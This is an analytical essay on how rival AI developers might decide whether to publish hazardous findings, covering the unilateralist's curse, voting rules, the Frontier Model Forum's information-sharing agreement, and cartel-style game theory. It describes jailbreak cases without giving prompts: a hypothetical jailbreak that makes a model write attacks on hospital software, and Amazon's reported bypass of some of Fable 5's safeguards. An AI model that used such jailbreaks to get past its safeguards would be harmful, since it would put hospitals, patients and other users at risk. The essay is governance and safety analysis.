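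Under moral deference, a firm keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member of the group decide, cuts the chance of wrongful publication from 65% to 16%, because one judgment replaces six. If the six developers instead vote and publish only when at least four are in favour, the chance falls to about 0.7%. That is roughly the same as when they pool their estimates, and each firm has to reveal only a yes or a no. However, the vote withholds more good findings than pooling does, because a tie blocks publication.

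The developers could require more than a simple majority to publish a finding. Li and Hai showed that the best voting rule becomes stricter as the harm from wrongful approval grows relative to the harm from wrongful rejection. Since nobody can undo a publication, the developers might reasonably require five votes out of six to publish the most dangerous findings.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggested deferring to existing laws and customs where these discourage acting alone. This wouldn't be enough for AI, because the developers work under different governments. If each follows its own national law, the country whose law most favours publication decides for the rest. When no vote is possible, a firm can imagine how the others would vote and act on the result. This would suit a developer that suspects its rivals have the same finding but doesn't dare to ask. However, it might guess their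 views wrongly, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

Moral deference is demanding, because a firm that is sure publication would protect hospitals must stay silent if its competitors disagree. It also works only if every holder takes part. If five developers accept the vote and the sixth follows its own estimate, the chance of wrongful publication is still at least the 16% that the sixth produces alone. Bostrom and colleagues discussed a similar case in which one of five nations wants to vote on a climate project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They thought the other four might fairly exclude it. Exclusion would make the vote fairer and might encourage the fifth nation to cooperate, but that nation could still go ahead.

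The six developers should agree on whether to publish the attack, but they should try different ways of fixing the software. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, for the chance that at least one of several searchers finds a hidden target. A higher chance is better here, and making the searchers all look in one place can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

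### When one firm can block a warning

The curse also works in reverse when an act needs everyone's consent, because one party's misjudgment can block it. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most kinds of resolution. Some vetoes serve a country's own interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgment of the common good.

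Suppose the six developers agree to warn the hospitals only if all six consent, and that the warning has a true value of +1. Each firm has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one firm blocks the warning is then 65%, the same as the earlier chance of wrongful publication. Giving every member a veto over disclosure would therefore make the group reveal too little instead of too much. A majority vote reduces the chance of both wrongful publication and wrongful silence.

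The developers can still issue a warning that was blocked earlier, but they cannot take back a published attack. This is a reason to make publication harder to approve than silence. It doesn't justify a veto, especially when patients are at risk while the firms argue.

### Objections from history and institutions

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, provided some of the best evidence against it. They admitted that the world might not be better off if everyone had followed it in the past, because much of what people now regard as progress was started by individuals their contemporaries disapproved of. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The 2013 version also discussed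 Galileo. Under the principle, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication Bostrom and colleagues called "embarrassing".

Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The vote could also include people who were unable to act themselves, and many members of the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Their most important reply was that the curse may have done good by offsetting an opposite bias. If scholars once deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Bostrom and colleagues thought this deference had weakened since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

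*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggested that people may already conform enough instinctively to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. Adding a deliberate rule to conform could then make them too cautious.

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this case at greater length. It lists pressures against acting alone, including loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, loss of funding, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do something. It cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as people who did great good by defying those around them. On this view, a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further, and anyone who wants to stop an action should argue about the specific harm that action would do.

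The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Many hazardous findings in AI fall under this exception. But altruists have published weapons secrets. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* deduced and printed how a hydrogen bomb works, a secret that only four governments were thought to have. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the staff had been wrong.

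People who replied to the post disagreed about whether the past is still a guide. One argued that the curse matters more now because new technology can have irreversible worldwide effects. Another answered that every age could have made that claim. A third proposed that people form their views independently, which makes any agreement stronger evidence, and then combine those views before making important decisions. This proposal is close to moral deference. It also fits the arithmetic of shared errors, since a vote among firms that have copied one another's opinions is worth little.

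Stuart Armstrong, who had proved the equilibrium result, accepted the theory but questioned how often it matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argued that societies have built institutions that already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch those side effects. Markets work partly because entrepreneurs try their ideas, even though they are often wrong about them. A single city is also unlikely to start cooling the planet while the rest of the world objects, because countries have long experience of negotiating over such things.

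Armstrong thought the curse remained serious in three situations: where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. Ordinary safety reviews were not designed for rare disasters, and data on them is so scarce that experts' estimates differ widely, which makes the curse stronger. Armstrong named future AI as a case that combined all three. Many, but not all, hazardous findings fit this description. Well-established customs govern the disclosure of flaws in ordinary software, but there may be no comparable institution for handling a method that makes biological weapons easier to build.

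### How well the model fits AI developers

The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that honest mistakes are the only problem, but AI developers also have commercial reasons to publish or stay silent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private laboratory that decides when to release a model by weighing its own profit against only a share of the harm. The same idea applies to a finding. Suppose that publication earns a firm a profit worth 1 and does harm worth 2, for an overall value of −1. A firm that counts only half of the harm calculates a value of 0, and with the usual errors it will publish half the time. If all six firms do the same, the chance that at least one publishes is about 98%.

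Pooling judgments doesn't correct a bias that all the developers share. If all six firms underweight the harm in the same way, so does their average, and they would still publish half the time. Bostrom and colleagues write in a note that a general bias towards optimism raises the risk of harmful action but has nothing to do with the unilateralist's curse. So although an agreement among developers can correct their honest disagreements, someone outside the industry has to correct a shared bias.

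The assumption that it makes no difference who publishes also does not hold when developers compete. The first firm to announce a discovery may gain customers or prestige that the others lose. A firm that expects a rival to publish soon may therefore publish first, even if it believes the finding is harmful.

The principle of conformity could help companies do harm. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a group of mafia bosses who run a cartel that any one of them could wreck by leaving. Society is better off if they find it hard to cooperate. But the bosses might believe they serve the common good, and a norm of deferring to the group would help hold the cartel together. AI developers that agree to withhold embarrassing test results would be in a similar position, and a single firm that published them anyway would benefit the public.

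Much therefore depends on who gets a vote. If only the firms that hold a finding can vote, the hospitals and their patients have no say. Neither does any developer that avoided the research as too dangerous, which tilts the result towards those who were less worried. But Bostrom and colleagues noted that outsiders cannot judge a secret without hearing it, and telling them may amount to releasing it. They suggested that the holders could imagine how informed outsiders would vote. Companies with money at stake may not do this fairly, so a small independent panel with access to the finding would probably be more reliable.

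There are also more parties than firms, because any employee who knows a finding can reveal it. Suppose ten people at each of the six developers know about the hospital attack. If all 60 made independent errors and published whenever their own estimate was above zero, publication would be almost certain. But colleagues see the same evidence and talk to one another, so 60 employees amount to far fewer independent judges. Anyone else who handles the finding is another party who could reveal it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a dangerous technical idea, and it urges caution on peer reviewers, editors and journalists as well as authors.

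Employees also have strong reasons to keep quiet. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed an open letter about the risks of AI and the need to protect whistleblowers. In the model, such penalties raise the threshold at which a person acts. If each of the 60 employees published only if their estimate was above +2, the chance that one of them wrongly reveals the hospital attack would fall to about 8%, even if their errors were independent.

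The same penalties discourage people from giving useful warnings. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained in 2024 that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. The company said it had never intended its policy to stop staff from raising them. California law protects workers who report legal violations, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that it doesn't cover those who disclose a serious danger to the public that breaks no law. An employee who thinks a withheld finding should go to the hospitals may therefore have no protected way to tell even the government, which could act on the warning without making the attack public.

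## How the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement works

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set up a private channel for developers to safely share findings they want to judge together. All six Forum members have signed the agreement behind it. The agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders have to infer its rules from the Forum's announcements, an issue brief and its director's testimony to Congress.

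### From the founding to the agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its mandate included setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. According to the list in the Forum's *Publications*, an executive director was announced that October, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under the section of US tax law that covers trade associations, though it does not lobby. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and members' representatives make up its board. If a member misused a shared finding, the board dealing with the matter would therefore consist of representatives of that member and its competitors.

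The agreement came 20 months after the Frontier Model Forum's founding. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated March 28, 2025, describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to set up legal protections. During that time, the Forum also briefed researchers at other member companies on the main lessons from several jailbreaks Anthropic had written up for publication and from OpenAI's reports on threats it had detected. These briefings carried little risk because the companies were making the material public anyway. The agreement also allows members to share findings that they may never publish.

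Membership does not seem to have changed since Meta and Amazon joined. In June 2026, Meserole named the same six companies to Congress and said that all of them were party to the agreement, which he called a voluntary "side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A Forum announcement that November named no new member and quoted executives from every member except Meta. That omission alone doesn't show that Meta has left.

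### What qualifies and who receives it

Suppose a researcher at one of the six companies finds a jailbreak that gets the company's newest model to write working attacks on hospital software. The same prompt may also work on competitors' models.

This finding clearly qualifies because a jailbreak falls under vulnerabilities, one of the Forum's three categories. The ability to write the attacks may also fall under another category, capabilities of concern. A flaw in the hospital software itself fits less well. According to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, the agreement targets risks that are hard to handle through existing channels, and software makers already have ways to receive reports of flaws.

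The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It wants to connect the teams that build defences and give them useful information without overwhelming them with low-value reports. This makes sense for jailbreaks, which an engineer at another company can quickly try on that company's model. But the scope excludes research methods such as training recipes, which developers would be reluctant to share with competitors anyway.

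The agreement is voluntary, so members do not have to share the findings it covers. The Forum has published no severity threshold above which a member must tell the others, and no deadline for doing so. A member that finds a jailbreak could share it the same day, fix its own model first, or tell nobody.

If the company does share the jailbreak, the other five members can receive it. The Forum has not explained whether a member can send a finding to only some of them. Governments do not receive findings automatically. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them, although Meserole noted that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. Officials and the hospitals would therefore learn of the jailbreak only if a company told them separately.

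More companies could qualify for membership than currently belong to the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria count a model as "frontier" if it outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer could therefore be several months behind the leaders and still pass the technical test. The criteria also require it to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, support outside evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. None of these criteria requires a company to withhold hazardous findings.

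### What recipients may do with a finding

Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. The issue brief lists nine:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that detect threats, and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Improve safety training, for example with artificial data that addresses a known gap |
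| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Design tests and simulated attacks that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures for safety and security |
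| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

A company that receives the hospital jailbreak could test its own models with it, train them to refuse the prompt and watch for customers who try it. It could not use the jailbreak to build a better hacking tool or to persuade a competitor's customers to switch.

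The boundary is harder to apply to a capability of concern. To find out whether its own model has the same dangerous skill, a company may need to draw out that skill as fully as it can. Its engineers then know how to do so, and they keep that knowledge when they return to other work. Even a short notice that a competitor's model has the skill is an idea hazard. A rule on use can't easily stop such knowledge from influencing what the company decides to build next, even if it stops the company from copying a document into a product plan.

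The published list of permitted uses doesn't include publishing the information or warning anyone outside the group. Most of the uses concern the recipient's own models, systems and policies. If one of the five recipients thought the hospitals needed to know about the jailbreak, the list wouldn't clearly permit it to tell them. It might have to ask the company that found the jailbreak to issue the warning. The full agreement may cover this situation, but the public documents don't.

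### Why sharing a finding does not oblige anyone to withhold it

The public descriptions of the agreement include rules for sharing and using findings, but no duty to withhold a finding from the public and no penalty for a member that reveals one.

Members that receive a finding probably have to keep it private, since publication is not a permitted use and the Frontier Model Forum has described the process as a "confidential exchange". But the company that made the finding is under no published restriction. It could send a jailbreak to the other five members and post it online a few days later. A second company that had found the same jailbreak before the message arrived could presumably publish its own version too.

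The information-sharing channel matters most when several companies reach the same result independently, because it could help them discover that they hold the same finding and give them the information they need to pool their judgments. However, the Forum has not described a vote or any other procedure for deciding together whether to publish.

The full agreement may contain stricter terms, such as the right to sue over a breach, which companies often include in confidentiality contracts. But people outside the Forum can't rely on a penalty they don't know exists. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but its enforcement powers were still undefined in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

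There is a reasonable argument for leaving out a duty to withhold. The Forum created the channel to get safety information to people who can use it, and according to the issue brief, sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. A company that had to ask its rivals before publishing its own research might not tell them about it. The jailbreak would then stay in use against the other five companies' models for longer.

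The opposite worry is that a company with a very dangerous finding has little reason to send it to five competitors without a firm promise that they will protect it. If so, members will mostly share findings that are low-risk to reveal, such as jailbreaks that everyone wants to fix, and withhold evidence about their most advanced models, where a leak would do the most damage. It is unclear which of these two effects is larger, because the Forum has published very little about what members have shared.

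### What members have shared so far

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", which are questions in biology or cybersecurity that can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Three months later it said the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

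A shared collection of jailbreaks lets a developer test a new model against prompts that have already worked elsewhere, which is much quicker than rediscovering them. Developers can also use a common set of dual-use prompts to find questions that one company's model answers and the others refuse.

The Forum's reports give no numbers, such as how many jailbreaks members shared in the first year. The Forum has also not given the date of any exchange, how long members waited before sharing, or an example of a flaw that a company repaired as a result. One member might have supplied most of the information while another only received it. The issue brief describes sharing as reciprocal, but no published rule requires a company to contribute in order to benefit. The Forum has not cited any outside check on these results.

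The reports also don't mention any case of a member delaying or cancelling a publication because of the agreement. Such a case would be the most direct evidence that the channel helps companies withhold findings, rather than helping them fix problems.

Confidentiality explains only part of this. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the number of findings in each category, the typical delay before sharing, or the number of members that had contributed. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could check those figures without publishing any jailbreaks. In May 2026 the Forum said it intended to publish more updates and lessons in the following months, so it may yet release some of this information.

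### Plans to include outsiders

In May 2026 the Forum repeated that it planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, but its November announcement did not name any outside company that had joined. A jailbreak that works on six companies' models may also work on a seventh's, and the seventh company's customers deserve the same protection.

Each new recipient is also another company that could reveal the finding. In the earlier calculation, where every holder relies on its own judgment, going from six holders to eight raises the chance of wrongful publication from 65% to about 75%. The increase would be smaller if newcomers reliably followed the rules on use, and zero if they had already found the jailbreak. The Forum could also limit the risk by sending outsiders the defence without the attack, such as an updated filter instead of the prompts it blocks,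 provided the filter does not reveal the method.

The Frontier Model Forum also plans to develop and share safety tools that it calls "too sensitive to release publicly". By May it was planning to host such tools as well as distribute them. The Forum has not described them in detail, but one possible example is a set of test questions about biological weapons. A small developer could use the questions to check whether its model gives dangerous answers, but a malicious person could use them as a guide to what to ask.

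Hosting these tools centrally would save developers from each having to build their own, but a single break-in could expose the whole collection. The Forum would also have to decide which outsiders to trust with the tools, and it has not yet published rules for access.

### Cooperation against model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors. They wanted to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more powerful one, in violation of the owner's terms of service. Bloomberg Law cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

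Preventing this matters for safety because, as Meserole told Congress, distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer releases it openly, anyone can use those capabilities, and the original company cannot block them. There is also a commercial reason, since a cheap copy can take customers from the company that paid to develop the original.

Sharing is easy under these conditions. If OpenAI notices a suspicious pattern of requests and tells Anthropic and Google, all three can look for it. None of them gains much by publishing the pattern, because that would help the copiers avoid detection. Each company has its own reason to keep the pattern secret, so no penalty is needed. The case shows that competitors can use the Forum for a problem that threatens all of them, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat a finding that one of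 them could profit from revealing.

### The jailbreak dispute behind the severity scale

In June 2026, a dispute between two members, Anthropic and Amazon, put the agreement to a harder test. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with strong safeguards. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The agreement covers this kind of vulnerability, but Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

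The finding soon reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call that officials had scheduled about something else, and then spoke to the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

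On June 12 the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

None of these accounts mentions the Forum's channel, so it is unclear whether Amazon used it. The published rules on use would not have stopped Amazon from going to the government, because they apply to information a member receives from others, and Amazon made this finding itself. Telling officials was also a form of restricted sharing, which may be the right response to a serious threat. But the episode could make companies more cautious about letting competitors examine their models, since one report led to the loss of Anthropic's most advanced products for more than two weeks.

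The two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic later added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

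Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to judge such findings, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum released its own version, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, in November 2026. The framework rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. It is meant to help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first and describe the risk to others in consistent terms.

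Such a scale could also help rivals decide what to withhold. In Anthropic's July draft, the rating depended partly on what attackers could already do with other tools. A jailbreak that revealed a major software flaw before anyone else could find it would rate as severe, but one that revealed the same flaw years later, when every scanner could detect it, would rate as zero. A technique that a trusted person kept confidential also scored lower for ease of discovery than one already online. Companies using this approach would have to consider how much secrecy reduces the danger and whether a finding is still worth keeping secret.

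The November announcement contains no rules on whom members should inform about a jailbreak or when they may publish it, and no penalty for ignoring a rating. The public can comment until December 21, 2026. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, two members could still disagree about whether the government needs to know about the same report, as Amazon and Anthropic did in June.

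## Whether developers gain by keeping silent

The Frontier Model Forum has published no penalty for a member that reveals a finding, so members have to want to stay silent. A firm may still publish a finding because it honestly misjudges the harm. The analysis here, however, assumes that every developer knows a finding is harmful and cares only about its own profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mostly made the same assumption about self-interest when they asked whether competition would push AI companies to neglect safety. The three researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, didn't think companies were so selfish. They treated the assumption as a kind of worst case, which shows how far self-interest alone can support an agreement.

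### Why silence fails in a single round

Suppose two developers have both found the attack on the hospital records system, and each must decide whether to publish it. The table gives one developer's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Firm publishes | 5 | 1 |

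If both firms stay silent, each gets 3, because customers still trust AI products and governments leave the industry alone. A firm that publishes alone gets 5 from the publicity and the customers it wins, while its silent rival gets 0. If both publish, they share the credit and the blame, and each gets 1. A firm gets more by publishing whatever its rival does, so two selfish firms will both publish and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed silent.

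Askell and colleagues listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate with a rival: greater trust that the rival will cooperate too, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss if it cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the rival's restraint, and a worse outcome for everyone if nobody cooperates.

Trust alone doesn't help in this example, because a firm that is certain its rival will stay silent still gets 5 by publishing and only 3 by staying silent. If publishing alone paid only 2, silence would be the better choice for any firm that thought its rival more than 50% likely to stay silent. Changing the payoffs can therefore matter more than building trust, although Askell and colleagues pointed out that each tends to strengthen the other.

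### When repeated dealings make silence pay

AI developers keep making new findings, so the same firms will choose many times whether to publish or withhold. Game theorists call this a repeated game. A firm that publishes may lose its rivals' cooperation later, and that loss can outweigh what it gains by publishing.

Let *c* be a firm's payoff per round from joint silence, and *d* its payoff in a round when it publishes while the others stay silent. Let *p*, which stood for a probability in earlier calculations, now be its payoff per round after cooperation collapses. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round relative to the present one, so if δ is 0.8, a payoff next round is worth 80% as much as the same payoff now. Let *q* be the chance that the other firms detect a defection and stop cooperating for good.

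A firm that always stays silent gets *c* now, δ*c* from the next round, δ²*c* from the one after, and so on. These payments add up to

*c* / (1 − δ)

If the firm defects once, it gets *d* now. With probability *q*, the others find out and it gets *p* in every later round. Otherwise cooperation continues and it gets *c*. Its total is

*d* + δ[*qp* + (1 − *q*)*c*] / (1 − δ)

Silence holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives the condition

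*d* − *c* ≤ *q*δ(*c* − *p*) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the firm's immediate gain from defecting, and the right side is its expected later loss, which depends on how likely the others are to notice, how much the firm cares about the future, and how much worse off it would be without their cooperation.

In the table, *c* is 3, *d* is 5 and *p* is 1. The condition becomes 2 ≤ 2*q*δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*). If detection is certain, silence holds as long as δ is at least 0.5. If the chance of detection is 25%, δ must be at least 0.8, and if it is 10%, δ must be at least 0.91.

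For a firm with a δ of 0.8, permanent silence is worth 15. Publishing the hospital attack under its own name, which the others are certain to notice, is worth 5 now and 4 later, or 9. But secretly profiting from the attack, with a 25% chance of detection, is also worth 15, so the firm has no reason to prefer silence. The agreement is therefore much better at preventing open publication than secret use.

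### What cartels show about detection

Economists developed this kind of reasoning to explain cartels, in which competing firms agree to keep prices high. Any member can gain by secretly offering customers a discount. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, took it as an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". Enforcing a cartel agreement mostly means detecting secret discounts, because the other members can match any discount they know about.

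The more often a firm cheats, the more likely its rivals are to catch it. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each secret discount, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers has about a 63% chance of exposure. With 1,000 customers, exposure is almost certain. Cartels should therefore be better at keeping prices high for many small buyers than for a few large ones.

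Misuse of a hazardous finding can be as hard to detect as a secret deal with one large buyer. A developer could sell the hospital attack to a single intelligence agency, or use a forbidden training recipe in a single model, with little risk of discovery. The risk would be much greater if the developer built the finding into a product with thousands of users.

Even when a finding comes out, the other developers may not know whom to blame. If the hospital attack appears on an anonymous forum, it could have come from any of the firms that hold it, from a thief, or from an outsider who found it independently. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this problem to deciding whether a die is fair. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds might attribute 20 losses out of 50 to bad luck, but not 400 out of 1,000. Cartel members can often learn from many sales, but AI developers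 may share only a few serious secrets a year, so they could need a long time to distinguish a cheat from an unlucky partner.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive this uncertainty. The firms in their model see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price could mean that a firm has produced too much or that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period before restricting output again.

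No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight these price wars because if they ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished.

AI developers could similarly suspend cooperation after every unexplained leak, but false alarms make silence less valuable. Let *f* be the chance that cooperation collapses for good in a round when everyone has stayed silent, and let *q* now be the chance that it collapses after a defection. With the same payoffs as before, δ must be at least 1 / (1 + *q* − 2*f*). If *q* is 25%, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.8 to 0.87. If the false-alarm rate is 12.5%, no firm that discounts the future at all will stay silent. Temporary suspensions, like those in Green and Porter's model, reduce the harm from false alarms but also deter cheating less.

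Developers can punish a company they suspect of breaking the agreement by no longer sending it findings, while they continue to share with the rest. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel can't single out a suspect this way because they all sell the same product at the same market price. Exclusion is also safer than retaliating by publishing more secrets. A price war at least benefits customers, but a series of retaliatory publications would put hospitals at risk, and developers might not believe anyone would carry out such a threat. However, exclusion does little to deter a company that is already ahead and learns little from its rivals.

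Stigler expected a cartel with weak enforcement to ask less of its members, either by keeping prices close to the competitive level or by covering only the sales it could monitor. A secrecy agreement could likewise cover only findings that offer little temptation or whose misuse is easy to notice, but it would then leave out many of the most dangerous findings.

### What the simple model misses

Developers cannot undo a leak the way a cartel can end a price war and restore the old price, because publication is permanent. They can punish the leaker only by withholding cooperation on future findings, so they need a steady supply of future findings that matter to the leaker.

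This makes the agreement weakest for exceptional findings. Suppose publishing one result would bring a firm 20 more than silence, instead of the usual 2, and later rounds are unchanged. Even if detection is certain, δ must then be at least 0.91 for the firm to stay silent. A firm that has withheld dozens of minor findings may still publish a finding that could make its reputation.

The weight a firm puts on the future also depends on whether it expects to need its rivals later. A patient firm might value the next round at 95% of the present one. But if it sees only an 80% chance that the relationship will last until then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is too low to sustain cooperation in the example with a 25% chance of detection. A firm has less to lose by defecting if it is close to a decisive lead and expects to stop needing the others, or if it is running out of money and doesn't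 expect to survive.

Askell and colleagues warned that if AI advances rapidly enough, responsible development may resemble a one-shot game more than a repeated one. They also thought that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a firm gains more by breaking an agreement when a small advantage can put it in the lead.

Silence is much easier to sustain when firms deal with each other often. A firm that values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain today values a gain next month at about 98%, so future cooperation is worth more to it if findings come up monthly. Sharing routine jailbreaks through the Forum helps in this way, since a firm that leaked a more serious finding could lose access to all of them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint research can also make companies depend on one another's commitment to safety, which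 makes reckless action by any one of them less likely. In the model, joint research increases *c* − *p*, the amount a firm loses in each round when cooperation ends.

The model also treats every choice as either silence or defection. Askell and colleagues noted that real cooperation comes in degrees and that a company may break an agreement without meaning to. For example, a developer might publish a general description of the hospital attack and believe it had kept its promise, while a rival thought the description detailed enough for attackers to use. If the agreement doesn't define what members must withhold, they may punish one another over a misunderstanding.

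### Quiet use and delayed detection

A firm can defect without publishing anything if it uses a finding that everyone has agreed not to use. The clearest case is a dangerous research method, which the firm's engineers could use for months before any sign of it appeared in a new model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar problem, but it concerns the speed of AI development rather than secrecy. Each of two firms can keep pace with safety research, or race ahead for higher profits and risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms see each other's progress immediately, they can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Under the model's assumptions, this works exactly when each firm expects to do at least as well under permanent restraint as in a permanent race.

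The threat of racing in response is weaker when firms are slow to see each other's progress. Suppose that a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races, and that each firm sees its rival's progress only after six months. A firm that cheats by racing can then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

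The effect of delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, restraint fails however short the delay. If it is very high, restraint survives any delay, because fear of disaster is enough to restrain each firm. In between, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could help by revealing progress before a model is released. An evaluator could also check whether a company was using a method it had promised to avoid, if the method left traces in the company's code or training records.

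Faster detection doesn't always help, though. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that must each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology, and that may suspect their rival will never stop. Both race until disaster strikes when trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make early stopping less likely, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

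The same temptation could arise if two developers agreed to give up a dangerous training method. Each would lose little by using the method until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, described a similar dilemma. Both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

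### How the payoffs differ by kind of finding

If a firm would be worse off leaking a finding than keeping silent, then *d* is smaller than *c* and the firm stays silent even if nobody can detect a violation. The four kinds of hazardous finding differ in how close they come to meeting this condition.

| Kind of finding | What publishing may bring | What publishing may cost | What quiet use may bring |
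|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of the firm's own model | A reputation for candour, especially after a fix | Misuse, embarrassment and lost customers | Very little |
| Evidence of a dangerous capability | Prestige, investors and recruits | Attention from regulators and thieves | A guide to which skills to develop |
| Flaw in an outside system | Credit for the discovery | Blame if attackers use it | Money from a secret buyer |
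| Research method | Academic credit and recruits | Loss of an advantage over rivals | Better or cheaper models |

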